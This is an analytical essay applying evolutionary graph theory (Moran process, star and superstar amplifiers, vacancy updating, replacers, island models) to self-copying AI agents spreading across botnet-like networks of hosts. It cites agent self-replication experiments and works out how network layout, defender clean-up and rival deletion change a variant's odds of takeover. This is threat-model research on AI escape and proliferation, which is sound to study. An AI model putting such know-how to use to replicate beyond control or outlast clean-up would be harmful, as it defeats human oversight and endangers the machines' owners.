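If the leaves of a star lose their links to the hub, the hub becomes a source, a host that copies to others but never receives a copy. The Mirai botnet had this layout. A variant on a leaf disappears when the next copy from the source replaces it, however fast the variant copies. A variant on the source eventually reaches every leaf, even if it copies more slowly than the resident. A randomly placed variant therefore has a 1/N chance of takeover, or 0.01% for 10,000 hosts, whatever its fitness.

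Lieberman and colleagues prove that a network gives odds of 1/N for every value of r if and only if it has exactly one source from which copies can reach all other hosts. A one-way chain is another example. If the four machines in Palisade's experiment had been full from the start, with each new copy replacing an old one, only a variant on the first machine could have taken over all four. With two sources, no single variant can take over, because each source keeps its own type forever. The two types go on replacing each other on the hosts that both sources can reach.

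Selection has a weak effect again if the source is a small group. Suppose ten servers copy freely to one another and also supply 9,990 devices, which send nothing back. To take over the whole network, a variant must start on one of the servers, which has a probability of 0.1%, and then spread to the other nine. For r = 1.1, the chance of taking over ten well-mixed servers is 14.8%, so the overall chance is 0.015%, compared with 0.01% for a neutral variant. The overall chance cannot exceed 0.1%, however large the variant's advantage. Lieberman and colleagues expect the tissues of long-lived animals to be organised similarly, with a few stem cells that renew all the others, because this slows the evolution of fast-dividing cancer cells.

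The star and the single-source network differ only in whether the leaves can replace the copy on the hub. For a variant with r = 1.1 among 10,000 hosts, allowing this raises the chance of takeover from 0.01% to 17.4%. Preventing it does not protect against slower variants. A variant that copies 10% more slowly has practically no chance of takeover in a well-mixed population of 10,000, but on a single-source network it has the same one in 10,000 chance as any other variant, because a mistake on the source spreads to every host.

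### The superstar and its correction

On a star, a variant passes through one hub and gains two factors of r. Lieberman and colleagues reasoned that a longer route would add more. Their superstar has a hub that copies to many large groups of hosts (reservoirs). The hosts in each reservoir copy only to the start of a one-way chain, and the end of the chain copies to the hub. A variant needs k copying steps to get from one reservoir host to another, with k = 2 for the ordinary star. They claimed that a variant on a large superstar has about the same odds of takeover as one with fitness r^k in a well-mixed population, which are about 1 − 1/r^k. With long enough chains, a variant with any advantage would be almost certain to take over.

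Seven years later, Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars*, proved that the formula fails for k = 5. They followed a single variant in a reservoir until it either died out or had a descendant that copied itself from the hub, which must happen before any takeover. A system of 31 equations gave the probability of that event, and so an upper limit on the odds:

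1 − (r + 1) / (2r⁵ + r + 1).

For r = 2, the limit is 95.5%, while the original formula gives 96.9%. The contradiction appears only for r of about 1.42 or more, but simulations showed that the formula was also too optimistic for smaller advantages. Díaz and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations for each value of k on superstars of about 40,000 nodes. The results for r = 1.1 were:

| Steps k | Odds by the original formula | Odds in simulation |
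|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.9% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 48.7% | 37.4% |
| 12 | 68.1% | 41.9% |

They thought the general idea was probably right and that 40,000 nodes might be too few to show it. Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013), in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*, confirmed this and found the mistake. The original proof had treated the occupants of neighbouring hosts in a chain as independent. In fact, a variant in the chain often copies itself onto its own earlier offspring, which gains nothing. Variants move down the chain in an unbroken block that grows at the front when its first member copies itself and shrinks at the back when a resident does. The block's average length on arrival rises only in proportion to the length of the chain. For chains of H hosts (H = k − 2) on very large superstars, the corrected odds lie between

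1 − 1 / [r⁴ (H − 1)(1 − 1/r)²] and 1 − 1 / (1 + r⁴H).

Both limits approach 1 as H grows, so the superstar can still make takeover almost certain, but the odds rise much more slowly with H than the original formula implied. For r = 2 and chains of 50 hosts, the odds are about 99.5%. For r = 1.1, the lower limit reaches 90% only with about 830 hosts in every chain. That limit also assumes far more than 830 reservoirs, each with far more than 830 hosts, so the network would need many millions of hosts.

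### How strong an amplifier can be

Mathematicians call a family of networks a strong amplifier if, for any fixed r above 1, the chance of takeover approaches 1 as the networks grow. According to Goldberg, Lapinskas and colleagues in *Asymptotically Optimal Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2016), *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) gave the first rigorous proof that strong amplifiers exist. The 2015 paper introduced the megastar, which is related to the superstar and also relies on one-way links. On a megastar with N hosts, the chance that an advantageous variant dies out is at most (log N)²³/√N. On a superstar, that chance is at least a constant divided by the cube root of N log N, which is larger than the megastar's bound when N is large enough.

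Goldberg and colleagues then showed that the megastar is close to the best possible. On any network where every host can reach every other, the chance of failure exceeds 1/(5r√N). For 10,000 hosts and r = 1.1, the odds of takeover therefore can't exceed about 99.8%. The upper bound they proved on the megastar's chance of failure is uninformative at that size, because a factor of (log N)²³ makes it far greater than 1.

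Many researchers believed that strong amplifiers needed one-way links. In *Amplifiers and Suppressors of Selection for the Moran Process on Undirected Graphs* (2016), Giakkoupis disproved this with a network of ordinary two-way links. Most of its hosts have a single link, which leads to one of a much smaller number of hubs, and the hubs have many links with each other. The chance of failure shrinks roughly as log N divided by the cube root of N. Goldberg and colleagues built a similar network at the same time, the incubator, and removed the logarithm. On their densest version, the chance of failure is at most

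71 / (r (r − 1)² N)^(1/3).

They also proved that no two-way network can do better than the cube root of N, apart from a constant factor that depends on r.

The incubator consists of many small stars whose hubs have links with every host in a large, well-mixed core. A variant usually starts on a leaf of one of the stars. Leaves are cold, so it survives there for a long time and keeps sending copies through the star's hub into the core. Most of these copies fail to spread, but one success is enough for the variant to take over the core. Variant copies then spread in large numbers from the core to the hubs of the other stars, and from there to the leaves.

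These results are of little use for a population of 10,000 agents. For r = 1.1, the incubator's guaranteed chance of takeover exceeds the star's 17.4% only above about 58 million hosts, and it reaches 90% at about 33 billion. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so real incubators may give high odds of takeover at much smaller sizes, but the theorems do not prove this.

If copies choose evenly among the links out of a host, strong amplification also requires some hosts to have ever more links as the population grows. Pavlogiannis and colleagues prove that if no host in such a network has more than c links, the chance of takeover cannot exceed 1 − 1/(1 + rc). With contact lists of at most ten devices and r = 1.1, that chance is at most 91.7%, however large the botnet is.

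### Two-way networks that suppress selection

Single-source networks suppress selection because most hosts cannot reach the rest of the population. Giakkoupis also built a strong suppressor in which all links run both ways and every host can reach every other. In that network, the odds of takeover for any fixed r fall towards zero as the number of hosts grows.

One version of this design has a main group of 10,000 hosts, a controlling group of 1,000 and a group of 100 decoys. Each main host is linked to one controlling host and all 100 decoys, so about 99% of the copies it makes go to decoys. A decoy receives about 99 copies per generation and makes about one, so a variant there rarely lasts long enough to spread further. Each controlling host is linked to only ten main hosts and sends all its copies to them. A main host therefore receives a copy from its controlling host about once in ten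 generations but sends one back only about once in 100. Nine in ten randomly placed variants start in the main group, and most of them disappear before they reach the controlling group.

The effect strengthens slowly as the population grows. Giakkoupis's upper limit on the odds of takeover is proportional to r² log N divided by the fourth root of N, and the fourth root rises only tenfold when the population, N, grows 10,000-fold.

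Small networks can suppress selection too, though only a little. In *Suppressors of Selection*, Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2016) calculated the odds of takeover on every two-way network of up to ten nodes and found exactly one suppressor with six nodes. Four of its nodes are all linked to each other. The other two nodes are linked to each other, and each is also linked to a separate pair of the four. The four inner nodes have a temperature of 1.08 and the other two 0.83, so the network is close to isothermal.

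Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues extended the pattern to larger networks by splitting a fully connected group into halves and linking each half to one extra node. Using exact formulas for six, eight and ten nodes, they proved that these networks lower the odds for every r above 1. They found the same for 12 and 24 nodes in simulations with 100 million runs for each fitness value, but the difference from a well-mixed population shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The effect also depends on the two extra nodes having equal numbers of links. If one is linked to one inner node and the other to three, the six-node network amplifies selection once r is large enough.

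A botnet whose links all ran both ways would therefore be unlikely to suppress selection strongly by accident. Permissions that work in only one direction suppress selection much more easily.

### Changes made while running and while copying

So far, a new variant has been equally likely to appear on any host, which is called uniform placement. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that uniform placement suits changes that are not tied to reproduction, such as mutations caused by cosmic rays or the exploration of new behaviours. If variants arise during copying instead, they appear where new copies land. Each host's chance of receiving one is then proportional to its temperature, which is called temperature placement.

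Self-copying agents could produce both kinds of variant. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, agents sometimes rewrote their own code after a failed attack. Such a change appears on the host where the agent is already running, so uniform placement fits if agents on all hosts are equally likely to make it. In Hintze's experiment, the errors arose while a model wrote the text for its offspring. Similarly, an agent could keep its own settings but install a modified version on another host. The modified version would then start at the receiving end of a copying link, as temperature placement assumes.

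*Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection* points out that the distinction makes no difference on an isothermal network, because equal temperatures make a new variant equally likely to start on any host. It matters greatly on a star with 10,000 hosts, where the hub has a temperature of 9,999 and each leaf has a temperature of about 0.0001. Nearly every variant that arises during copying therefore starts on the hub, where a copy from a leaf almost always replaces it before it can reproduce.

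For r = 1.1, the chance of takeover drops from 17.4% to about one in 27,000, far below the 9.1% in a well-mixed population. A neutral variant's chance drops from one in 10,000 to about one in 50 million. Because the star now lowers the odds for both neutral and advantageous variants, *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* classes it as a suppressor of fixation rather than of selection. The superstar has the same weakness because, as Jamieson-Lane and Hauert explain, variants made during copying mostly land at the start of a chain, where the many reservoir hosts soon overwrite them.

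If some variants arise while agents are running and others during copying, the star's effect depends on the mix. With r = 1.1, variants that arise while running have a 17.4% chance of taking over, and those that arise during copying have almost none. The average exceeds the 9.1% chance in a well-mixed population only if more than about 52% of variants arise while running. A star would therefore amplify selection if its agents mostly learn or edit themselves as they run, and suppress it if they mostly modify their offspring.

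Other networks have this problem too. Tkadlec and colleagues calculated the odds of takeover for all 11,117 connected two-way networks of eight nodes, with r = 1.1. The star had the highest odds under uniform placement, but no network had higher odds than the well-mixed population under temperature placement.

Amplifying variants made during copying also requires self-loops and unequal link weights. A self-loop is a link from a host to itself, which lets a new copy replace its parent, as when an agent writes a modified version of its files and restarts from them. Pavlogiannis and colleagues prove that under temperature placement, the odds of takeover cannot exceed 1 − 1/(r + 1) without self-loops, or 1 − 1/(4r + 2) without unequal weights. For r = 1.1, these ceilings are 52.4% and 84.4%.

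With both features, even a star can keep its advantage. In the Looping Star, an agent on a leaf usually replaces itself and only occasionally sends a copy to the hub. Most new variants therefore start on leaves, where they last longer, and the odds of takeover are again 1 − 1/r² under either placement.

Pavlogiannis and colleagues show that almost any connected network with self-loops becomes a strong amplifier if its links have suitable weights. They divide the network into a small central part, which they call the hub, and many short branches that hold most of the population. The weights direct copies along each branch towards the hub. A variant first spreads to the inner end of its branch, then sends copies into the hub until it takes over there, and finally takes over the other branches one at a time.

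The design depends on precise preferences about where copies go, which the experiments with self-copying agents did not measure. Agents that mostly updated themselves in place and only occasionally sent copies elsewhere would have the self-loops but not necessarily the right weights. For example, adding the same self-loop to every host in a fully mixed or otherwise isothermal network would leave the odds at 9.1%, because all the temperatures would still be equal.

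## Eviction, vacancy and unequal hardware at each host

In the birth–death process, a copy loses its host only when a new copy evicts it. But a host can also become vacant because the machine crashes, its owner reinstalls the system, or a provider shuts it down. If an agent on another machine later installs itself there, removal has come before copying. Biologists model this order of events with death–birth updating. Each step first vacates one host, chosen at random with equal probability. The copies with links into that host then compete for it, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness multiplied by the weight of its link.

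The right rule depends on how the agents behave. Guan and colleagues' worm skipped occupied machines, so on a full network it could only have filled vacancies. Agents that deleted their rivals' files would replace each other by eviction.

In a well-mixed population, the order barely affects the odds of takeover. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*, give the death–birth odds as

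ρ = (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^(N−1)).

For r = 1.1 and 10,000 hosts, the variant has a 9.1% chance of taking over every host, the same as under birth–death updating. With only ten hosts, the chance is 14.2%, slightly below the 14.8% under birth–death updating, because the variant's own host may be the first to fall vacant.

On an uneven network, the order of death and birth can reverse which starting hosts favour a variant. When death comes first, vacancies arise equally often at every host, but a copy with many links can compete for more of them. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixed updating in structured populations* that a neutral variant's chance of takeover is then proportional to the number of links its starting host has. In a botnet, a neutral variant that starts on a device with 20 neighbours is four times as likely to take over as one that starts on a device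 with five. Under birth–death updating, it is a quarter as likely.

With equal turnover, new copies also land on every host equally often. A variant is therefore equally likely to start on any host, whether the change happened while an agent was running or while it was being copied.

### A star whose hosts fall vacant

Under birth–death updating, a large star network nearly doubles the odds that a variant with a slight advantage takes over. Suppose instead that copies only fill vacancies, and that a single leaf runs the variant.

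1. If that leaf falls vacant, the variant dies out, because only the hub can refill a leaf and the hub runs the resident.
2. The hub falls vacant as often as the leaf does. All N − 1 leaves then compete to refill it, and the variant wins with probability r / (r + N − 2).
3. The variant therefore reaches the hub before it dies with probability r / (N − 2 + 2r), or about r/N.

For r = 1.1 and 10,000 hosts, that chance is 0.011%. Under birth–death updating, the leaf would have kept its variant for thousands of generations and repeatedly sent copies to the hub.

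A variant that reaches the hub refills every leaf that falls vacant, so on average it holds about half the leaves by the time the hub itself next falls vacant. Its chance of takeover from there is about r/(r + 1), or 52.4%. But only one starting host in 10,000 is the hub. The exact formula in Brewster and colleagues' paper again gives an average chance of about r/N across all starting hosts for a large star.

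| Network of 10,000 hosts, r = 1.1 | Odds if new copies evict | Odds if copies fill vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Ring | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Star | 17.4% | 0.011% |

A neutral variant has a 0.01% chance of takeover on all three networks under either rule, so a 10% advantage barely improves a variant's chances on the vacancy-filling star. A disadvantage also has little effect, which means the star suppresses selection under this rule. In a star of 100 hosts, a variant with r = 0.9 has a 0.9% chance of takeover, compared with about three in a million in a well-mixed population of that size.

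The ring has a milder effect. The isothermal theorem no longer guarantees a faster-copying variant's odds, which are reduced at the start. A lone variant on a ring competes with one resident for each of the two neighbouring hosts, so its first gain is only 2r/(r + 1) = 1.05 times as likely as its extinction, instead of r = 1.1 times. Once it has two hosts, the ratio returns to r. *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2015) proves that rings of four or more hosts lower the odds for slower variants too, so a ring is neither an amplifier nor a suppressor.

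### Random networks and the limits on amplification

To find out how common such reversals are, Hindersin and Traulsen generated random networks of up to 14 nodes by linking each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, and discarded any that fell into separate pieces. For each network they calculated the odds of takeover at r = 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. They counted a network as an amplifier if it lowered the odds at 0.75 and raised them at all three values above 1, and as a suppressor if it did the reverse. They solved the equations for every possible arrangement of the two types (16,384 on 14 nodes) instead of running simulations, because most networks differ so little from a well-mixed population that simulation noise could hide the difference.

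Nearly all the networks with unequal temperatures amplified selection under birth–death updating. Under death–birth updating, Hindersin and Traulsen found no amplifiers, and nearly every network suppressed selection. A sample of 500 random networks with one-way links also contained no amplifiers under death–birth updating, but it contained some amplifiers and many suppressors under birth–death updating.

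These networks are tiny, and random networks lose their amplifying effect under birth–death updating as they grow. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, point out that the two update rules still give different results on a star network, however large it is. For a botnet of 10,000 devices, the update rule would therefore matter most if a few hosts had most of the links.

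Tkadlec and colleagues proved that no network can amplify strongly when copies only fill vacancies. If a variant starts on a host with d neighbours, that host falls vacant before any of them with probability 1/(d + 1), and the variant then dies out however fast it copies. A more careful version of this argument shows that the probability of takeover cannot exceed 1 − 1/(r + 1) on any network, including those with one-way or weighted links. For r = 1.1, this limit is 52.4%. The megastar and the incubator, which make takeover almost certain in very large populations under birth–death updating, cannot do so here.

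Amplification also stops once r is high enough. Tkadlec and colleagues show that any network that is not fully connected gives lower odds than a well-mixed population once r exceeds 2N². For 10,000 hosts, that threshold is 200 million, which is too high to matter in practice, but amplification may end at a much lower r.

The fan, a network that amplifies slight advantages under death–birth updating, is a star whose leaves are joined in pairs and whose hub has only weak links to them. Each pair could be two servers that restore each other from backups and only rarely use a central one. When one server falls vacant, its partner nearly always refills it. A lone variant therefore has an even chance of filling its pair, whatever its fitness, because the outcome depends on which server falls vacant first.

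After that, pairs compete through the hub, and the variant's advantage counts three times. It helps the variant win the hub, helps its copy on the hub win a leaf from a resident partner, and helps variant pairs keep out residents that come from the hub. For a large fan, the variant's odds of taking over are ½ × (1 − 1/r³), or 12.4% for r = 1.1, compared with 9.1% in a well-mixed population. Above r = 1.62, the odds are lower in the fan than in a well-mixed population, because the even chance at the start reduces them more than the cubed advantage raises them.

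It is not always necessary to know the update rule. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) presents networks that raise a fitter type's odds of taking over under both kinds of updating, for any relative fitness r between 1 and 1.2.

### Mixing evictions with vacancies

A population of agents could easily experience both events. Let δ be the share of replacements that begin with a vacancy. For any δ above zero, Tkadlec and colleagues prove that the odds of takeover cannot exceed

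1 − 1/(r/δ + 1),

and that every amplifier stops working once r is high enough. With r = 1.1, this ceiling is 99.1% if 1% of replacements begin with a vacancy, 91.7% if 10% do, and 68.8% if half do. These limits leave plenty of room for amplification, but common networks fall far short of them.

For a star of ten hosts with r = 2, Tkadlec and colleagues calculated odds of 49.4% at δ = 0.2, just above the 49.1% for a well-mixed population. At δ = 0.5, the star's odds fell below 37%, compared with 47% for the well-mixed population. Vacancies weaken amplification less in networks with several hubs. In one of their examples, each of ten hubs is linked to all 90 leaves. This network amplifies slight advantages even when up to nearly half of all replacements begin with a vacancy, because ten hubs together evict leaves more often than one hub can.

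Large stars are much more fragile. Dew and Overton modelled them with separate rates of birth and natural death, meaning death not caused by a rival. When a new copy lands on an occupied host, it and the existing copy are equally likely to survive. When a copy dies naturally, its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. The model reduces to birth–death updating if there are no natural deaths, and approaches death–birth updating as they become very frequent.

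Dew and Overton find that a large star of N hosts becomes a suppressor before the natural death rate reaches about 1/√N of a resident's birth rate. For 10,000 hosts, that is 1%, so if residents make one copy a day, one natural death every 100 days on each host is enough. For a million hosts, one every 1,000 days is enough.

Their result for very large stars gives the variant a (r − 1)/(r + 4μ) chance of taking over, where μ is the natural death rate. If residents copy once a day and defenders clear each machine after ten days on average (the median detection time that Air and colleagues cite), μ is 0.1. A variant with r = 1.1 then has a 6.7% chance of taking over the star, compared with 17.4% without natural deaths. If defenders clear each machine after one day on average, the chance falls to 2.0%. In a large well-mixed population, the chance is 9.1% at all three death rates.

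Vacancies hurt a faster variant on a star in two ways. Whichever type holds the hub fills any vacant leaf, so faster copying helps the variant only when it copies from a leaf into the hub. The hub's occupant can also fill several vacant leaves before a new copy evicts it, so the variant grows in a few large bursts and its early survival depends more on luck.

Clearing machines one at a time would therefore weaken selection for faster copying on a star network, even if agents refilled every machine. Slower-copying variants would have better odds, but the population would not shrink in these models, because they keep all hosts occupied.

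The value of controlling the hub also depends on whether replacements begin with an eviction or a vacancy. Brewster and colleagues give exact odds for a neutral variant that starts there. On a star of 10,000 hosts, its chance of takeover is about one in 100 million if all replacements are evictions and one in 10,000 if half are. The chance rises to about 1% when 99% of replacements begin with a vacancy, and to 50% when all do. Even rare evictions remove most of the hub's advantage, because thousands of leaves send their copies to the hub.

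When birth–death and death–birth updating are equally common (δ = 0.5), a neutral variant has the same 1/N chance of taking over from any starting host on any two-way network. A mixture can therefore give odds outside the range set by the two pure rules, so measuring the odds under each pure rule is not enough to predict the odds under a mixture. In an example from *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, a neutral variant starting on one node of a five-node network has a 19.4% chance under birth–death updating and 16.7% under death–birth updating, but 20% under an equal mixture.

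### Variants that never overwrite their own kind

A variant can also gain hosts by choosing its targets better. In the ordinary Moran process, many new copies land on hosts that already run the same type, which changes nothing. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, study replacers, whose offspring always take over a host running another type if one is within reach. Guan and colleagues' worm already left its own copies alone, and a similar worm would become a replacer if it also recognised and deleted rival agents.

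Suppose a replacer copies as fast as the residents. With replacers on i of the N hosts in a well-mixed population, their number is (N − 1)/(N − i) times as likely to rise as to fall. A lone replacer has no advantage, because every other host runs the resident. When replacers hold half the hosts, the ratio is about 2, and it keeps rising as residents become scarcer.

This raises the chance of takeover from 1/N to about √(2/(πN)). With 10,000 hosts, a replacer's chance is 0.8%, or 80 times that of an ordinary neutral variant. If the replacer also copies 10% faster, its chance is 9.1%, the same as for any other variant with that speed advantage, because most failures happen while it has only a few copies, when its targeting makes little difference.

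Being a replacer helps slower copiers more. In a population of 100, a replacer with r = 0.9 has a 2.7% chance of takeover, compared with about three in a million for an ordinary variant with the same r. Once replacers hold every host, they are very hard to dislodge. An ordinary variant with equal copying speed has a 1% chance of taking over from 100 ordinary residents, but only about a 2/e⁹⁹ (2 × 10⁻⁴³) chance against 100 replacers.

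Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak also let offspring occasionally switch between the two types. In a large population with rare switches, replacers dominate in the long run even if they copy at little more than 1/e, or 37%, of the ordinary type's speed. An agent could therefore spend more than half its time inspecting targets and still win eventually. But this could take an enormously long time, because a slower replacer's chance of taking over from a single copy shrinks exponentially with population size. One with r = 0.9 would practically never take over 10,000 hosts this way.

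Sparse links help replacers from the start. On a large ring, a lone replacer with r = 1 is as likely to gain a second host as to disappear. Once it has two hosts, the replacers at each end always copy onto a resident's host, while the residents next to them make half their copies onto hosts that residents already hold. The number of replacers is then twice as likely to rise as to fall, so a lone replacer has a one in three chance of takeover, however long the ring is.

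The situation changes when the residents are replacers too. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, show that a new replacer's chance of taking over a well-mixed population of replacers is only

1 / (1 + 1/r)^(N−1).

Every resident that copies itself now targets the lone invader. With 100 hosts, an invader that copies ten times as fast as the residents has about a 0.008% chance of taking over. The paper calls this "survival of the first", because the first replacer to take over can hold off much faster successors.

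This protection depends on how many residents can reach the invader. On a large ring, only two residents can reach it, and an invading replacer with r = 1.1 has a 4.8% chance, about half the ordinary value. If every host has at least D neighbours, the chance is at most 1/(1 + 1/r)^D. For r = 1.1, this bound is 0.16% with 10 neighbours and about two in a million with 20. Long contact lists would therefore protect a botnet's first replacers better than short ones.

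An invader's chance of taking over depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues simulated replacers with r = 1.5 on several networks of 100 nodes, each with four neighbours. The invader's chance was below 0.2% on a square grid but above 7% on a chain of tightly linked groups. On the chain, an invader can fill one group and then take the next, so it rarely faces many residents at once.

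### Hosts that suit some agents better than others

A single value of r implies that a variant has the same advantage on every machine. An agent that needs a powerful GPU might copy quickly on a few hosts and slowly on the rest. Kaveh, McAvoy and Nowak (2017), in *Environmental fitness heterogeneity in the Moran process*, let fitness depend on both the type and the host in a well-mixed population. If the population is large, selection favours the variant whenever its average fitness across all hosts exceeds the resident's. Its odds of takeover ρ then satisfy

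average over hosts of a / (b + aρ) = 1,

where a is the variant's fitness on a host and b is the resident's average fitness.

Suppose 15% of hosts have GPUs, about the same share as in the worm study. The variant copies three times as fast as the resident on those hosts, but 20% more slowly elsewhere. Its average fitness is 1.13, and its chance of takeover is 8.1%, compared with 11.5% for a variant with a steady fitness of 1.13. Starting on a GPU host raises the uneven variant's chance to 20%, while starting elsewhere lowers it to 6.1%. Uneven performance always lowers a favoured variant's odds, because early bad luck hurts them more than early good luck helps. Uneven performance by the residents makes no difference in a large well-mixed population, because the variant competes against their average.

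On a sparse network, it matters which hosts are neighbours. *Genotype specificity and spatial arrangement govern the direction and magnitude of selection* (Nemati, Kaveh and colleagues, 2026) studies rings and square grids in which half the hosts are good and half are poor. If good and poor hosts alternate, an exact formula gives the odds. The table gives the results for a large population in which the variant's average fitness is 1.1 and the resident's is 1.

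| Whose speed depends on the host | Variant's fitness (good, poor) | Resident's fitness (good, poor) | Odds of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 | 9.1% |
| The resident's | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 21.1% |
| Both | 1.6, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.5 | 11.5% |
| The variant's | 1.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 | Practically zero |

The variant does best when only the residents' fitness is uneven, because it can persist next to residents with low fitness. It fails when its own fitness is uneven, even though its average is 1.1 and it would have a 7.6% chance of succeeding in a well-mixed population. On an alternating ring or grid, every copy that leaves a good host lands on a poor one. The variant's prospects then depend on the product of its two fitness values, 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is below the resident's 1 × 1. An agent that runs very well on some machines and badly on neighboring ones could therefore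 lose to an agent whose performance is mediocre on all of them.

Grouping the good hosts would help such an agent. Nemati and colleagues calculated a variant's odds for 946 arrangements of good and poor hosts on a ring of 64, with an average variant fitness of 1.5. When only the variant's speed depended on the host, its odds rose as similar hosts became more clustered. When only the residents' speed depended on the host, the variant's odds were highest with good and poor hosts thoroughly mixed. When both types were equally sensitive to the host, partial clustering gave the variant the lowest odds. Arrangement changed the size of these effects but not their direction, and it stops mattering when every host can reach most of the others.

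In these models, a variant that depends on GPUs would do better if GPU machines sat side by side in data centres, with sparse links between them, and worse if the same machines were scattered among household devices. The models of unequal hosts all use birth–death updating, and a poor host in them only slows copying. Weak household devices might also crash or go offline more often, which would add vacancies that the models leave out.

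## Clusters of agents linked by migration

In the networks described so far, every point held a single agent. Agents in cloud accounts and closed company networks may be better described by a network in which each point is a cluster of agents and the links carry only the few copies that leave it. The simplest version is the island model, in which all clusters are the same size and a copy that migrates is equally likely to arrive in any other cluster. For example, a population of 10,000 agents could consist of 100 clusters with 100 hosts each.

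In 1970, the geneticist Takeo Maruyama showed that this division hardly changes a new variant's odds of takeover, even though the variant must now take over 100 clusters one after another. *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population* (Barton, 1993) restates his result that, if clusters are stable and migration is symmetric, an advantageous variant's chance of takeover does not depend on how the population is divided.

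### Why even exchange leaves the odds unchanged

Selection and drift can change a cluster only if it contains both types. If the variant holds a share p of a cluster, the product p(1 − p) measures how mixed the cluster is. It is zero when one type holds every host and largest when each type holds half. Let H be the average of p(1 − p) over all clusters. For a small advantage s in a population of 10,000, one generation of the Moran process gives

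expected rise in the variant's overall share = s × H

variance of the random change in that share = 2H / 10,000

Suppose the variant makes up 1% of the population. If every cluster contains one variant copy, H is 0.0099. If the variant instead makes up half of each of two clusters and is absent from the rest, H is 0.005. Selection raises the variant's share about half as fast in the second case, but the variance of the random changes also halves. The variant's chance of taking over depends on the ratio of these two quantities, and H cancels out of that ratio, so dividing the population slows the process without favouring either type.

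This argument requires that migration alone leave the variant's overall share unchanged on average, which biologists call conservative migration. If the clusters are equal in size, each must receive as many copies as it sends. *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* notes that the result then also holds for disadvantageous variants. The isothermal theorem for single agents relies on a similar balance, and Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, show that this theorem and Maruyama's result are special cases of a more general one.

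Maruyama's result is a good approximation for small advantages. Barton calculated the odds without the approximation for clusters of ten copies and a variant with a 5% advantage. Cutting migration to a tenth lowered the odds by only about 0.2% of their value.

### When whole clusters disappear

The result fails if entire clusters vanish and copies from elsewhere refill them. A cloud provider might close an account with 100 agents, and an agent in another account might then open a replacement. Whitlock (2003), in *Fixation probability and time in subdivided populations*, points out that earlier work generally assumed that each cluster contributes to the next generation in exact proportion to its current size. The closure breaks this assumption because the closed account contributes nothing and the account that supplies the replacement contributes more than its share.

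Barton splits a takeover into two stages. The variant first wins its own cluster and then spreads from cluster to cluster. Take many clusters of 100 hosts, a variant with r = 1.1 and a migration rate of 0.0001, and suppose that each cluster closes once in 1,000 generations on average. With the Moran odds for each cluster, Barton's argument runs as follows:

1. The variant wins its first cluster with a probability of 9.1%.
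2. A variant cluster sends out 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 copies per generation. Each has a 9.1% chance of taking over the resident cluster it reaches, so a variant cluster converts others at a rate of 0.00091 per generation.
3. The cluster itself closes at a rate of 0.001 per generation. Migrating residents almost never win it back, so closure is the only real danger.
4. A single copy from a randomly chosen cluster refills each closed cluster with its descendants. On average, a variant cluster founds new clusters in this way at a rate of 0.001 per generation, the same rate at which it closes.
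5. Variant clusters therefore multiply at a rate of 0.00191 and disappear at a rate of 0.001. The chance that they do not all die out is 1 − 0.001/0.00191, or 48%.

The variant's overall chance of takeover is 48% of 9.1%, or 4.3%. If clusters close only once in 10,000 generations, it is 8.2%.

Cluster closures affect both types equally, but they add randomness unrelated to copying speed, which matters most when a variant's advantage is slight. A variant with r = 1.01 has a 0.99% chance of taking over when clusters are stable, but only a 0.13% chance if each cluster closes once in 1,000 generations. Clearing machines one at a time does not have this effect in a large well-mixed population.

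A variant's chance of takeover depends heavily on who refills an empty cluster. If the cluster's 100 founders come from many clusters, they compete with each other as the new cluster forms, which gives selection another chance to act. The variant with r = 1.1 then has an 8.2% chance of takeover, instead of 4.3%, at the same rate of closures. Barton finds that closures can never reduce the odds by more than half when founders come from many clusters, but can reduce them much further when each cluster has a single founder. An agent acts as a single founder when it opens a new account and fills it with its own copies.

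*Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* treats a population divided into clusters, some of which close, as equivalent to an undivided one with a different size and selection coefficient. Closures reduce the product of these two numbers, so advantageous variants are less likely to take over and harmful ones more likely. This assumes that closures happen at random. If a cluster's survival depends on how its agents behave, selection may favour restraint in copying.

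### Clusters that settle before the next migrant arrives

In *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2021) study unequal migration between stable clusters. They assume migration is so rare that one type fills a cluster before the next migrant arrives. Births, deaths and migrations are separate events in their model, so they do not have to choose between birth–death and death–birth updating.

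Once each cluster contains only one type, a cluster can change type only if a migrant's descendants take it over. In clusters of 100 with r = 1.1, a variant copy that arrives in a resident cluster has a 9.1% chance of taking it over, compared with about one in 138,000 for a resident copy that arrives in a variant cluster. If the migrants are new copies, variant clusters also send out 1.1 times as many as resident clusters do.

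A variant cluster is about 13,800 (1.1^100) times as likely to convert a resident cluster as a resident cluster is to convert a variant one. For clusters of N copies, this ratio is r^N. A whole cluster therefore behaves like a single agent with a relative fitness of r^N, so the formulas for single agents also apply to clusters.

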